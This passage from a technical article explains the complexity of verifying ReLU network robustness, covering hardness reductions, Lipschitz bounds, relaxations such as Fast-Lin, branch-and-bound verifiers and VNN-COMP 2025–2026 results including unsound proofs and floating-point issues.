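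These results rule out only polynomial-time algorithms. To rule out slower ones, researchers use a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(δn) in the worst case, for some fixed δ > 0. Under this hypothesis, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* also shows that no algorithm running in time 2^o(nᶜ) can achieve an approximation ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where c is some constant between 0 and 1.

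### Computing a slope instead

If the margin at an input is 2 and its slope is never steeper than 4, the network's answer cannot change within distance 0.5 of that input. CLEVER builds on this idea by estimating how steep the margin gets instead of searching for an adversarial example.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly can be just as hard, as the maximum-cut network shows. Its margin is a constant minus the sum of |x_i − x_j| over the edges, and in the l-infinity norm the Lipschitz constant of that sum is twice the maximum cut. For the triangle, the sum is 2(x₁ − x₃) wherever x₁ > x₂ > x₃, so the gradient there is (2, 0, −2) and the slope is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, twice the maximum cut of 2. Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly therefore also gives the maximum cut. For this network, the minimum adversarial distortion is exactly the margin at the centre divided by the Lipschitz constant,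 so computing either the distortion or the Lipschitz constant gives the other.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, had already proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Lipschitz constant of a network with a single hidden layer is at most a given number in the l2 norm. In each region of such a network, the gradient is a weighted sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. The hard part is finding which attainable combination of units gives the longest sum.

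Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the constant in the l1 or l-infinity norm to within a ratio of order d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0, where d is the length of the network's description. For d = 10,000 and c = 0.1, d^(1−c) is about 4,000, while the natural logarithm of d is about 9.2. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the largest group of people in which no two are friends, which is exceptionally hard to approximate.

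*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that approximating a network's Lipschitz constant within any ratio is NP-hard. The proof uses networks with one hidden layer for which it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, and passes the output through one more ReLU. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is greater than 0. An algorithm with any guaranteed ratio must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would settle the NP-hard question.

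This argument needs two hidden layers, which Froese and colleagues call three layers because they count the output. It fails with one hidden layer because a polynomial-time test can tell whether such a network is zero everywhere. Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is still hard with one hidden layer, and Froese and colleagues extend Scaman and Virmaux's result to every l_p norm. The proofs concern the global Lipschitz constant, but any inputs that give a positive output in the construction lie in a box of known size, so the argument also covers the local Lipschitz constant for a ball that contains the box.

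Turning robustness into a slope problem therefore does not make it easy, and a method based on slopes has to compromise on something. Jordan and Dimakis's program LipMIP trades speed for exactness. It computes the local Lipschitz constant exactly by mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming in which some variables, here the on-off states of the units, must be 0 or 1. This takes exponential time in the worst case, though such solvers usually finish much sooner. A run that stops early still returns a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect LipMIP to scale to the largest image classifiers.

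Other methods accept a looser bound. A ReLU never makes a slope steeper, so multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the weight layers gives a quick upper bound for the whole network. In the three-neuron network, the first layer has weights 1, −1 and 1, and the second has −1, −1 and −3. Their l2 norms are √3 and √11, so the bound is about 5.7, while the true constant is 4. The gap widens with depth. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case in which the directions that different layers stretch most are unrelated, and found that the product is too large by a factor of about π per hidden layer, or about 100 for five weight layers. CLEVER instead estimates the slope from samples, so its result is not guaranteed.

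### Few inputs or few layers

The reductions so far use networks whose number of inputs grows with the formula or graph, so they don't show whether verification is still hard when the number of inputs is small. Some networks that people want to verify have very few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied, for example, have five.

Exact verification is easier when the network has few inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. A hundred lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible activation patterns never occur. With d inputs and n units, the number of regions is at most on the order of nᵈ, and each further hidden layer can divide every region again. A network with ℓ layers, counting the output, and at most n units in each hidden layer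 has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and solves a linear program in each, which takes polynomial time if ℓ and d are fixed.

That may still be far too slow. The collision-avoidance networks have six hidden layers of 50 units, for which the formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. The result is so large because the exponent grows with the number of inputs, d. A running time such as 2ᵈ·N², where N is the length of the network's description, would be much better than Nᵈ. For d = 10 and N = 10,000, 2ᵈ·N² is about 10¹¹, while Nᵈ is 10⁴⁰. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d)·Nᶜ, where f can be any function but the exponent c does not depend on d.

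The counterpart of NP-hardness in this setting is W[1]-hardness. The standard hard problem is again finding k mutual friends among n people, with k as the parameter. Trying all groups takes time of order nᵏ, and nobody knows an algorithm that keeps k out of the exponent of n. A problem is W[1]-hard if the friends problem reduces to it in a way that keeps the new parameter bounded by a function of k. Such a problem is fixed-parameter tractable only if every problem in W[1] is. Most researchers believe that each of the classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on is strictly larger than the one before.

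Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with ℓ layers ever has a positive output is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs, for every ℓ ≥ 2. The difficult part of the proof is representing a group of k friends with only about k inputs, however many people there are. For one hidden layer, they use a version of the problem in which the people are divided into k teams and the group must contain one person from each. The network has one input per team, and the input's value indicates which person is chosen.

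Each person gets a whole number, chosen so that every pair of people has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. If 1 and 2 belong to one team and 4 and 8 to the other, the possible sums across teams are 5, 6, 9 and 10, and only 1 and 8 add up to 9. For each team, the network adds a function that is zero except for narrow spikes of height 1 at its members' numbers. For each pair of teams, it adds a function of the sum of their two inputs, with a spike wherever that sum equals the sum of two friends' numbers. Each spike can be built from three ReLU units.

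With k teams there are k + k(k − 1)/2 such functions. Their total reaches this number only if every input corresponds to a person and those people are all friends with each other. If no such group exists, at least one function is zero for any choice of inputs, so the total is always lower by at least 1. Subtracting a suitable constant therefore gives a network whose output is positive somewhere exactly when the group exists. All the spikes lie in a bounded box, so the same construction proves that checking robustness in an l-infinity ball is W[1]-hard.

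Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm finds k mutual friends in time f(k)·n^o(k), for any function f. The reduction extends this limit to networks. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs. The enumeration algorithm's exponent grows at this rate, so enumeration is essentially optimal in that sense. The hypothesis does not rule out a smaller constant in the exponent, such as n^(d/2) in place of nᵈ, which could save a lot of time on a particular network.

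Depth has a similar effect. Froese and colleagues show that the question is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. A single number can hold many choices in its digits, as 407 holds 4, 0 and 7. The network's first layers extract one digit each, and its later layers check whether the choices satisfy a formula. For a fixed number of inputs, the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers, again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

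### Narrow networks

The one-input networks are deep and have wide layers. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and at most four units in each layer, when linear constraints define the allowed inputs and the unwanted outputs.

Their networks simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's memory, a string of zeros and ones, as a single number between 0 and 1. The number is written in base 4, with the digit 1 for each zero and the digit 3 for each one. Because the digits 0 and 2 are never used, there is a fixed gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3, so a continuous function can distinguish them.

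The difficulty is similar to the one posed by inputs of ½ in the 3-SAT reduction. A verification question covers every point of a box, but few of those points are valid encodings, and a continuous function that maps every point to a valid encoding must map the whole box to a single point. Bournez and colleagues therefore detect invalid inputs instead of correcting them. One of the four numbers passed from layer to layer starts at zero and rises permanently as soon as the network reads an invalid digit. The output constraints can then exclude every input that raised it.

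The paper concludes that, in practice, verification takes more computation as a network gets deeper, or as a system applies the same network more times, and that narrowing the layers does not help. With no limit on the number of repetitions, the problem is undecidable at width 4, meaning that no algorithm settles every case.

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function doesn't make verification easy either. With six units per layer, verification is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and other common choices. This result allows a small tolerance on the output, because exact questions about such functions raise unsolved problems about decidability.

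### Random noise on the weights

A network that encodes a formula has special weights, such as exactly 1 or 1/2. Perhaps the hard cases depend on these exact values, and a little noise would remove them. Noise has this effect on the simplex method for linear programming. The method takes exponential time on some carefully built problems, but Spielman and Teng showed that it is fast on average once small random noise is added to any problem, an approach called smoothed analysis.

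Soltanalian proved that no such result holds for exact ReLU verification, under an assumption explained below. An adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1. Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, and the results are rounded and kept between −2 and 2. No sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every network the adversary might pick.

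The proof reduces from 3-SAT, using a better network than the earlier reduction did. The network represents each literal by a value between 0 and 1, as before, and uses four ReLU units per clause. Three units compute ReLU(literal − ½), each with weight 2/3. The fourth has weight −1 and computes ReLU(average − ⅓), where the average is over the clause's three literals.

| Values of the three literals | Three literal units | Fourth unit | Total for the clause |
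|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

A true clause contributes 1/3 however many of its literals are true, and a false one contributes nothing. Inputs of ½, which satisfied every clause of the earlier network, now lower the output. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never reduces the total, which gives the identity

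max g = (m − unsat)/3,

where g is the network's output, the maximum is over all inputs between 0 and 1, m is the number of clauses, and unsat is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. For the formula with all eight clauses over three variables, unsat is 1 and the maximum is 7/3.

One false clause changes the maximum by only 1/3, and noise on thousands of weights could easily hide that difference. The proof therefore uses Håstad's stronger result that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum is m/3 for the first kind and at most 3m/10 for the second. A threshold halfway between these two values is m/60 from each.

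For any input, the noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average, and the proof needs this bound to stay below m/60. Both numbers grow in proportion to m, so the gap remains in large networks, and the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. The proof would fail with twice as much noise, because the bound would then exceed m/60. The result leaves open whether much larger noise makes verification easy.

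The assumption is that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every instance. This assumption is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for randomised algorithms.

The problem is harder still when an adversary, rather than chance, changes the weights. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks whether any choice of weights within given small intervals leads to an unwanted output. The weights are now unknowns that multiply other unknowns, so the constraints are no longer linear. The question becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem that most researchers believe lies outside NP. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, whose units output their weighted sums unchanged. With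 fixed weights, verifying such networks takes polynomial time.

### Binary units and finite precision

Some networks replace the ReLU with a function that returns only +1 or −1, which saves memory and computation on small devices. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) shows that verifying these binarised networks is NP-complete. When the inputs are also +1 or −1, the reduction from 3-SAT needs no gadget to exclude values in between. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the literals in a clause, a unit that outputs the sign of q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + 2 returns −1 only when all three are −1, so it computes their "or".

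They also study occlusion, in which an attacker covers a rectangle of the image. If the attacker may choose every covered pixel separately, deciding whether the network's answer can change is NP-complete. If the whole rectangle must have one colour, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Each unit in the first layer then depends on a single number, the colour, and switches at most once as the colour varies. Later layers receive only the outputs of these units, so they add no new switching points. With 1,000 units in the first layer, the colours divide into at most 1,001 ranges, and the network's answer is the same throughout each range. Testing one colour from each range is therefore enough to decide whether the answer can change for that position of the rectangle.

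Verifying a deep ReLU network against the same attack is hard. The attacker still chooses only one number, the colour, but each ReLU layer can add new switching points, and the hardness result of Froese and colleagues for networks with one input applies. Binary units therefore make verification easier than ReLU units do, but only when the attacker has a single number to choose.

Verification can also remain hard when networks use finite-precision arithmetic, as they do on actual computers, instead of real numbers. The set of possible inputs is then finite, but it can be too large to search. Wurm reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer classified verification for networks that use fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic and found it PSPACE-complete when the constraints refer to the bits of the numbers. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,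 including all of NP and coNP, so finite precision can make the problem harder in theory.

### Easy cases and trained networks

Several restrictions make verification tractable. The most useful in practice is a limit on the number of ReLU units that could be either on or off within a given ball. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* separates these undecided units from those that are on at every input in the ball and those that are off at every input. Only the undecided units need both cases considered, so if there are k of them, verification takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs, whatever the size of the rest of the network. That is about a million programs for 20 undecided units and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Shrinking the ball can reduce k but never increase it, so a large network may be easy to verify at a small radius and infeasible to verify at a larger one.

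Slopes are also easy to compute for some networks. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Froese and colleagues show that such a network's Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time in the l1 norm. In the l-infinity norm, their method takes time 2ᵈ times a polynomial, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d. The choice of norm alone can decide whether a slope is easy to find. For example, the sum in the maximum-cut network is input-convex, and its l1 constant is the largest number of edges at any vertex, but its l-infinity constant is NP-hard to compute.

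The undecidability result for repeated networks needs no unproved assumption. The other hardness results rule out fast algorithms only under unproved assumptions, some stronger than others. The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP both imply P ≠ NP, so a proof that P = NP would refute all of these assumptions. None of them has been proved, since P versus NP is still open. If only the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed, the NP-hardness results would still rule out polynomial-time algorithms, but a method much faster than enumeration might exist for networks with few inputs. Soltanalian in July 2026 and Froese and colleagues in September still used them as standard assumptions.

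Even if all these hardness results are true, they do not show that trained networks are hard to verify. Each reduction builds a network whose weights encode a formula, a graph or a machine, and nobody has shown that training on images produces anything similar. Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim that typical trained networks are hard, and the theorem on noise does not show it either, because an adversary still picks the network before the noise is added. The approximation results have the same limit. On small MNIST networks, the fast certificates in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* came within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact distance, although no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such a factor for every network unless P = NP.

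A theory of trained networks would have to measure difficulty one network and one input at a time. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, do this for networks that use powers such as z² in place of the ReLU. The inputs at which such a network's answer changes satisfy a polynomial equation, and finding the nearest one means solving a system of polynomial equations. The total number of solutions, including complex ones, is a measure of how much work an exact method has to do. This total depends on the architecture and drops for special values of the weights, while the number of real solutions also varies with the input. For simple attention modules, which compute cubic polynomials, the total was smaller than for a generic cubic equation in the same number of variables. Alexandr and colleagues add that there is still little theory of how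 a network's structure determines how hard it is to verify.

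## What a certificate is and what it costs to obtain one

The hardness results do not predict how long a trained network will take to verify, but one can find out by running a verifier, a program that tries to determine whether the network's answer stays the same within a given radius of an input. If the verifier proves that the answer stays the same within radius r, the proof is a certificate for that radius, and the minimum adversarial distortion is greater than r.

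A certificate covers one network, one input, one norm and one radius. It does not cover other inputs or larger changes to the same input. To rate a whole network, researchers usually fix a radius and report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds a certificate.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can return "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "robust" when an adversarial example exists within the radius. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a correct "robust" or "not robust".

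A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, because it never answers "robust", but it is useless. Users therefore also need to know the share of questions on which a verifier reaches a verdict. A program that always answers "not robust" is also sound and always reaches a verdict, but it is wrong about every robust network. Users can rule out such programs by asking for an adversarial example with every "not robust" verdict. A "robust" verdict has no equally quick check, so users mostly have to trust the verifier.

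### Bounding the margin with intervals

The fastest sound verifiers use a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and usually some that the network does not have. If the margin stays positive under these constraints, it also stays positive in the network. If the constraints allow a margin of zero or less, the cause may be a behaviour that the network does not have, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

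The simplest relaxation bounds each unit's value with an interval. It starts with the range of each input, computes the lowest and highest values each unit in the first layer can take, and passes these intervals on to the next layer. This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

In the three-neuron network, let x range from −ε to ε, with ε at most 1. Then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and ε, and so does ReLU(−x), while ReLU(x − 1) is always 0. Putting the worst value of each unit into the margin gives

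g(x) ≥ 2 − ε − ε − 0 = 2 − 2ε.

This bound is positive for every ε below 1, so intervals certify every radius below 1 but no larger radius, although the true distance is 1.25. The bound is too low because it allows ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) to both equal ε, which would require x to be ε and −ε at once.

### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Fast-Lin, one of two methods in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, avoids this loss by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. Units that are always on or always off within the ball are already linear, so Fast-Lin leaves them alone. For an undecided unit, whose input y ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, it uses two parallel lines:

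u·y/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u·(y − l)/(u − l).

The upper line connects the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, and the lower line passes through the origin. If y ranges from −1 to 3, both lines have slope ¾. The upper line matches the ReLU exactly at the ends, with values of 0 at y = −1 and 3 at y = 3. At y = 0, it gives ¾, although the ReLU is 0.

In the three-neuron network, all three units enter the margin with a negative weight, so a lower bound on the margin needs only the upper lines. For ε up to 1 they are

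ReLU(x) ≤ (x + ε)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + ε)/2.

When we add them, x cancels and the sum is ε, so the margin is at least 2 − ε. For ε above 1, the third unit is undecided as well. Its input ranges from −1 − ε to ε − 1, which gives

ReLU(x − 1) ≤ (ε − 1)(x + ε)/(2ε).

The bound on the margin is now 2 − ε − 3(ε − 1)(x + ε)/(2ε), which is lowest at x = ε, where it equals 5 − 4ε. This is positive for every ε below 1.25, so Fast-Lin certifies every radius up to the true distance. The bound is exact here because the margin is smallest at an end of the interval, where the upper lines touch the ReLUs.

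In a network with several layers, Fast-Lin starts from the output and substitutes the lines for one layer after another until the bound is a single linear expression in the inputs. The lowest value of this expression over a ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times the l_q norm of its coefficients, the same norm that turns a gradient into a slope. This formula makes a search unnecessary, and bisection on ε then finds the largest radius that the method can certify.

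Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex on the small networks where its radii came within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact distances. On larger networks, where exact distances were infeasible to compute, the paper compared its methods with slower certificates from linear programming. The radii were within 35 per cent of each other, usually within about 10 per cent, and the new methods were 33 to 14,000 times faster. They took tens of seconds on a single processor core for image classifiers with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons.

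The paper's other method, Fast-Lip, computes an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the margin by that bound gives a certified radius, as long as the result is no larger than the radius of the ball on which the bound holds.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Each layer's bounds depend on those of the layers before it, so errors accumulate. For example, a network might compute 2|x| − 1 in every layer, using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x starts between −1 and 1, every layer's output stays in that range. Intervals again allow both ReLUs to be large at once, so they give an upper limit of 3 after one layer, 7 after two and 2,047 after ten.

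Fast-Lin is exact on this network, because x cancels as before, but it loses precision on others. Suppose a network applies the ReLU several times in a row to a number x between −1 and 1. Only the first application has any effect, since ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x). After one layer, Fast-Lin's lines are x/2 and (x + 1)/2, which are ½ apart. The lower line is −½ at x = −1, so Fast-Lin's bounds on the second unit's input include negative values. The actual input is never negative, but Fast-Lin now treats the second unit as undecided and relaxes it too. The lines become x/3 and (x + 2)/3, which are ⅔ apart. After k layers the gap is k/(k + 1).

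The same thing happens in larger networks. Loose bounds on one layer widen the intervals of the next. Wider intervals leave more units undecided and push the two lines of each undecided unit further apart, which loosens the bounds again.

A better lower line prevents the loss in this example. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. A slope of 0 gives a lower bound of 0 on the ReLU's output, and with that bound the second unit is no longer undecided. The best slope differs from unit to unit, so later verifiers search for good slopes, which takes more time but tightens the bounds.

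### Settling the question exactly

A complete verifier has to deal with the undecided units without relaxing them. One way is to describe the network to a mixed-integer solver. For an undecided unit with input y and output z, the description adds a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ y − l·(1 − a).

When a = 1, the constraints force z = y and the unit is on; when a = 0, they force z = 0 and it is off. The solver looks for the smallest margin in the ball. If we relax the requirement that each unit be either on or off, and let a take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, and the highest z that the constraints allow is exactly Fast-Lin's upper line.

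Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method to networks with ReLUs. It stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU equation. It fixes these violations one at a time and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to. Many units never need a split, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more in their experiments.

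Reluplex's developers tested it on 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* reports that Reluplex could still take a few hours for a single input.

Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines splitting with fast relaxations. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is not positive, it picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off, and computes a new bound for each. It drops every case with a positive bound and splits the others again.

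The three-neuron network at radius 1.2 needs only one split, even with plain intervals. Over the whole ball, intervals give a lower bound of 2 − 1.2 − 1.2 − 3 × 0.2 = −1, which neither proves nor rules out robustness. Splitting the unit ReLU(x) gives two cases. If it is off, x lies between −1.2 and 0, only ReLU(−x) can be on, and the bound is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. If it is on, x lies between 0 and 1.2, ReLU(−x) is zero, and the bound is 2 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.2. Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust at radius 1.2.

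At radius 1.5, the lower bound on the margin is again positive, at 0.5, when ReLU(x) is off. When ReLU(x) is on, the bound is −1, so the verifier splits ReLU(x − 1) as well. If that unit is off, x is at most 1 and the margin is at least 1. If it is on, no undecided units remain and the margin is 5 − 4x. Its lowest value is −1, at x = 1.5, which the verifier returns as an adversarial example.

Once every unit is fixed, the remaining problem is linear, so branch and bound always finishes. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of units. In practice, the running time depends on how many cases the bounds eliminate early. Tighter bounds eliminate more cases but take longer to compute, and much of the engineering in modern verifiers goes into this trade-off. When a network has only a few inputs, splitting the ball itself into smaller boxes is often faster.

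### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Since 2020, a yearly competition called VNN-COMP has run verifiers on the same questions, on hardware of equal cost. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, and the time limits added up to 132 hours. Some questions concern robustness, and others concern properties such as whether a controller keeps a system stable. An input that violates the property is called a counterexample, which for robustness is an adversarial example.

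α,β-CROWN won. It is a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics processors and finds good slopes for its lower lines by gradient ascent. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108 and had no incorrect results. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 2,679 and 2,637.

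The share of settled questions varies a lot between benchmarks, and the number of parameters explains little of this variation. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
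| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 2026 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84% | 2026 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 2026 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 88% | 2025 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 63% | 2025 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 2025 |

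Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the collision-avoidance networks. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its questions the attacker can change only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, but their attention layers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The people who propose a benchmark also choose its difficulty. For the vision transformers and the two sets of residual networks, they removed the images that a basic bound could already certify, so the percentages are not the share of all images that α,β-CROWN could settle.

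Proofs are harder to obtain than counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple runs a standard attack, then tries linear bounds without splitting, and stops if neither works. On the collision-avoidance networks, it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs.

Many of the questions that still time out concern networks from certified training, which makes networks easier for verifiers to certify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers, using a convolutional design called CNN-7 and a wider version of it, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with radii in the l-infinity norm and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out.

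| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Certified plus timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
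| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

An image that times out may or may not be robust, so the true share of robust images lies between the certified accuracy and the last column. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network had more than twice as many timeouts. If 90 per cent of the timed-out images are robust for each network, then about 73 per cent of all images are robust for the wide network and about 72 per cent for the standard one. The ranges overlap in all three pairs. Sound certificates can therefore fail to show which of two models is more robust, because a lower certified accuracy may only mean that a network is harder to verify.

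### Proofs that turned out to be wrong

A verifier is a large piece of software, and a bug can make it unsound even if its method is sound. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance. They check counterexamples by running the network. If a tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, they count the proof as correct. Nobody refuted the 1,982 proofs by α,β-CROWN, but the organisers did not check them independently.

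Some benchmarks have known answers so that they can expose false proofs. For SoundnessBench, the α,β-CROWN team built networks with counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. All 50 questions in the 2025 edition had a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found one for every question, but NeuralSAT reported 12 false proofs and CORA, another verifier, reported 18.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 3-SAT formulas into networks using gadgets modelled on those of Katz and colleagues. A second output rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. Half of the benchmark's 100 formulas are satisfiable. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA classified all 100 correctly. PyRAT found satisfying inputs for all 50 satisfiable formulas, but within the time limit it proved only 9 of the other 50 unsatisfiable. The formulas had at most 100 variables, so these results do not conflict with the hardness theorem.

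A few entries in the competition are not designed to be sound. SobolBox samples points from the ball, improves the most promising ones by local search, and reports that the property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its author calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers in 2025, 382 of its claimed proofs passed the strict scoring but were counted as errors when the organisers accepted counterexamples that hold to within 10⁻⁶.

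NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, had a similar problem. Under the strict scoring it came first on CIFAR-100, with proofs for 190 of the 200 questions, but α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the same 200. The two tools had therefore earned points for contradictory answers on at least 19 questions. Under the more tolerant scoring, NNV received 19 penalties and a benchmark score of zero. The false proofs probably came from a statistical method that NNV can use for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

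In 2026, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result in the main track, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool called Agate had 955. These totals also include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Agate's author reports a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

### Real numbers and floating point

Most certificates describe a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every step. The result can therefore depend on the order of the steps, which can vary with the hardware and the software library.

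In extreme cases, rounding can make a valid certificate fail on the deployed network. Suppose a network adds 10⁸, 3, −10⁸ and −3, in that order. The exact sum is 0. In the common 32-bit format, the representable numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 3 rounds back to 10⁸ and the computed total is −3. If the three-neuron network added this total to its margin, the margin at x = 0 would be 2 in real arithmetic and −1 on the computer. The certificate for radius 1.2 would still be correct for the real-number network, but the deployed network would give a different answer even at the starting input.

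Trained networks rarely combine numbers of such different sizes, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. Errors this small matter only where the margin is close to zero. But the margin is zero at the minimum adversarial distortion, so any method that determines this distance precisely has to work where rounding can change the answer.

This happened at VNN-COMP in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that changed the network's answer on one machine but not on another. They published two rankings, one that required a counterexample to hold exactly on the organisers' machine and one that allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Several scores differed between the rankings, and the tools NNV and nnenum swapped places.

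Tolerances also cause difficulty because they change which inputs count as counterexamples. The three-neuron network is robust at radius 1.2499999. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the radius, x = 1.25 would count as a counterexample, and both "robust" and "not robust" would be correct answers. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and they ran the network in one fixed software version. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot count against another tool's proof. They call the rule a compromise. It makes the results reproducible, but borderline cases still depend on the reference software.

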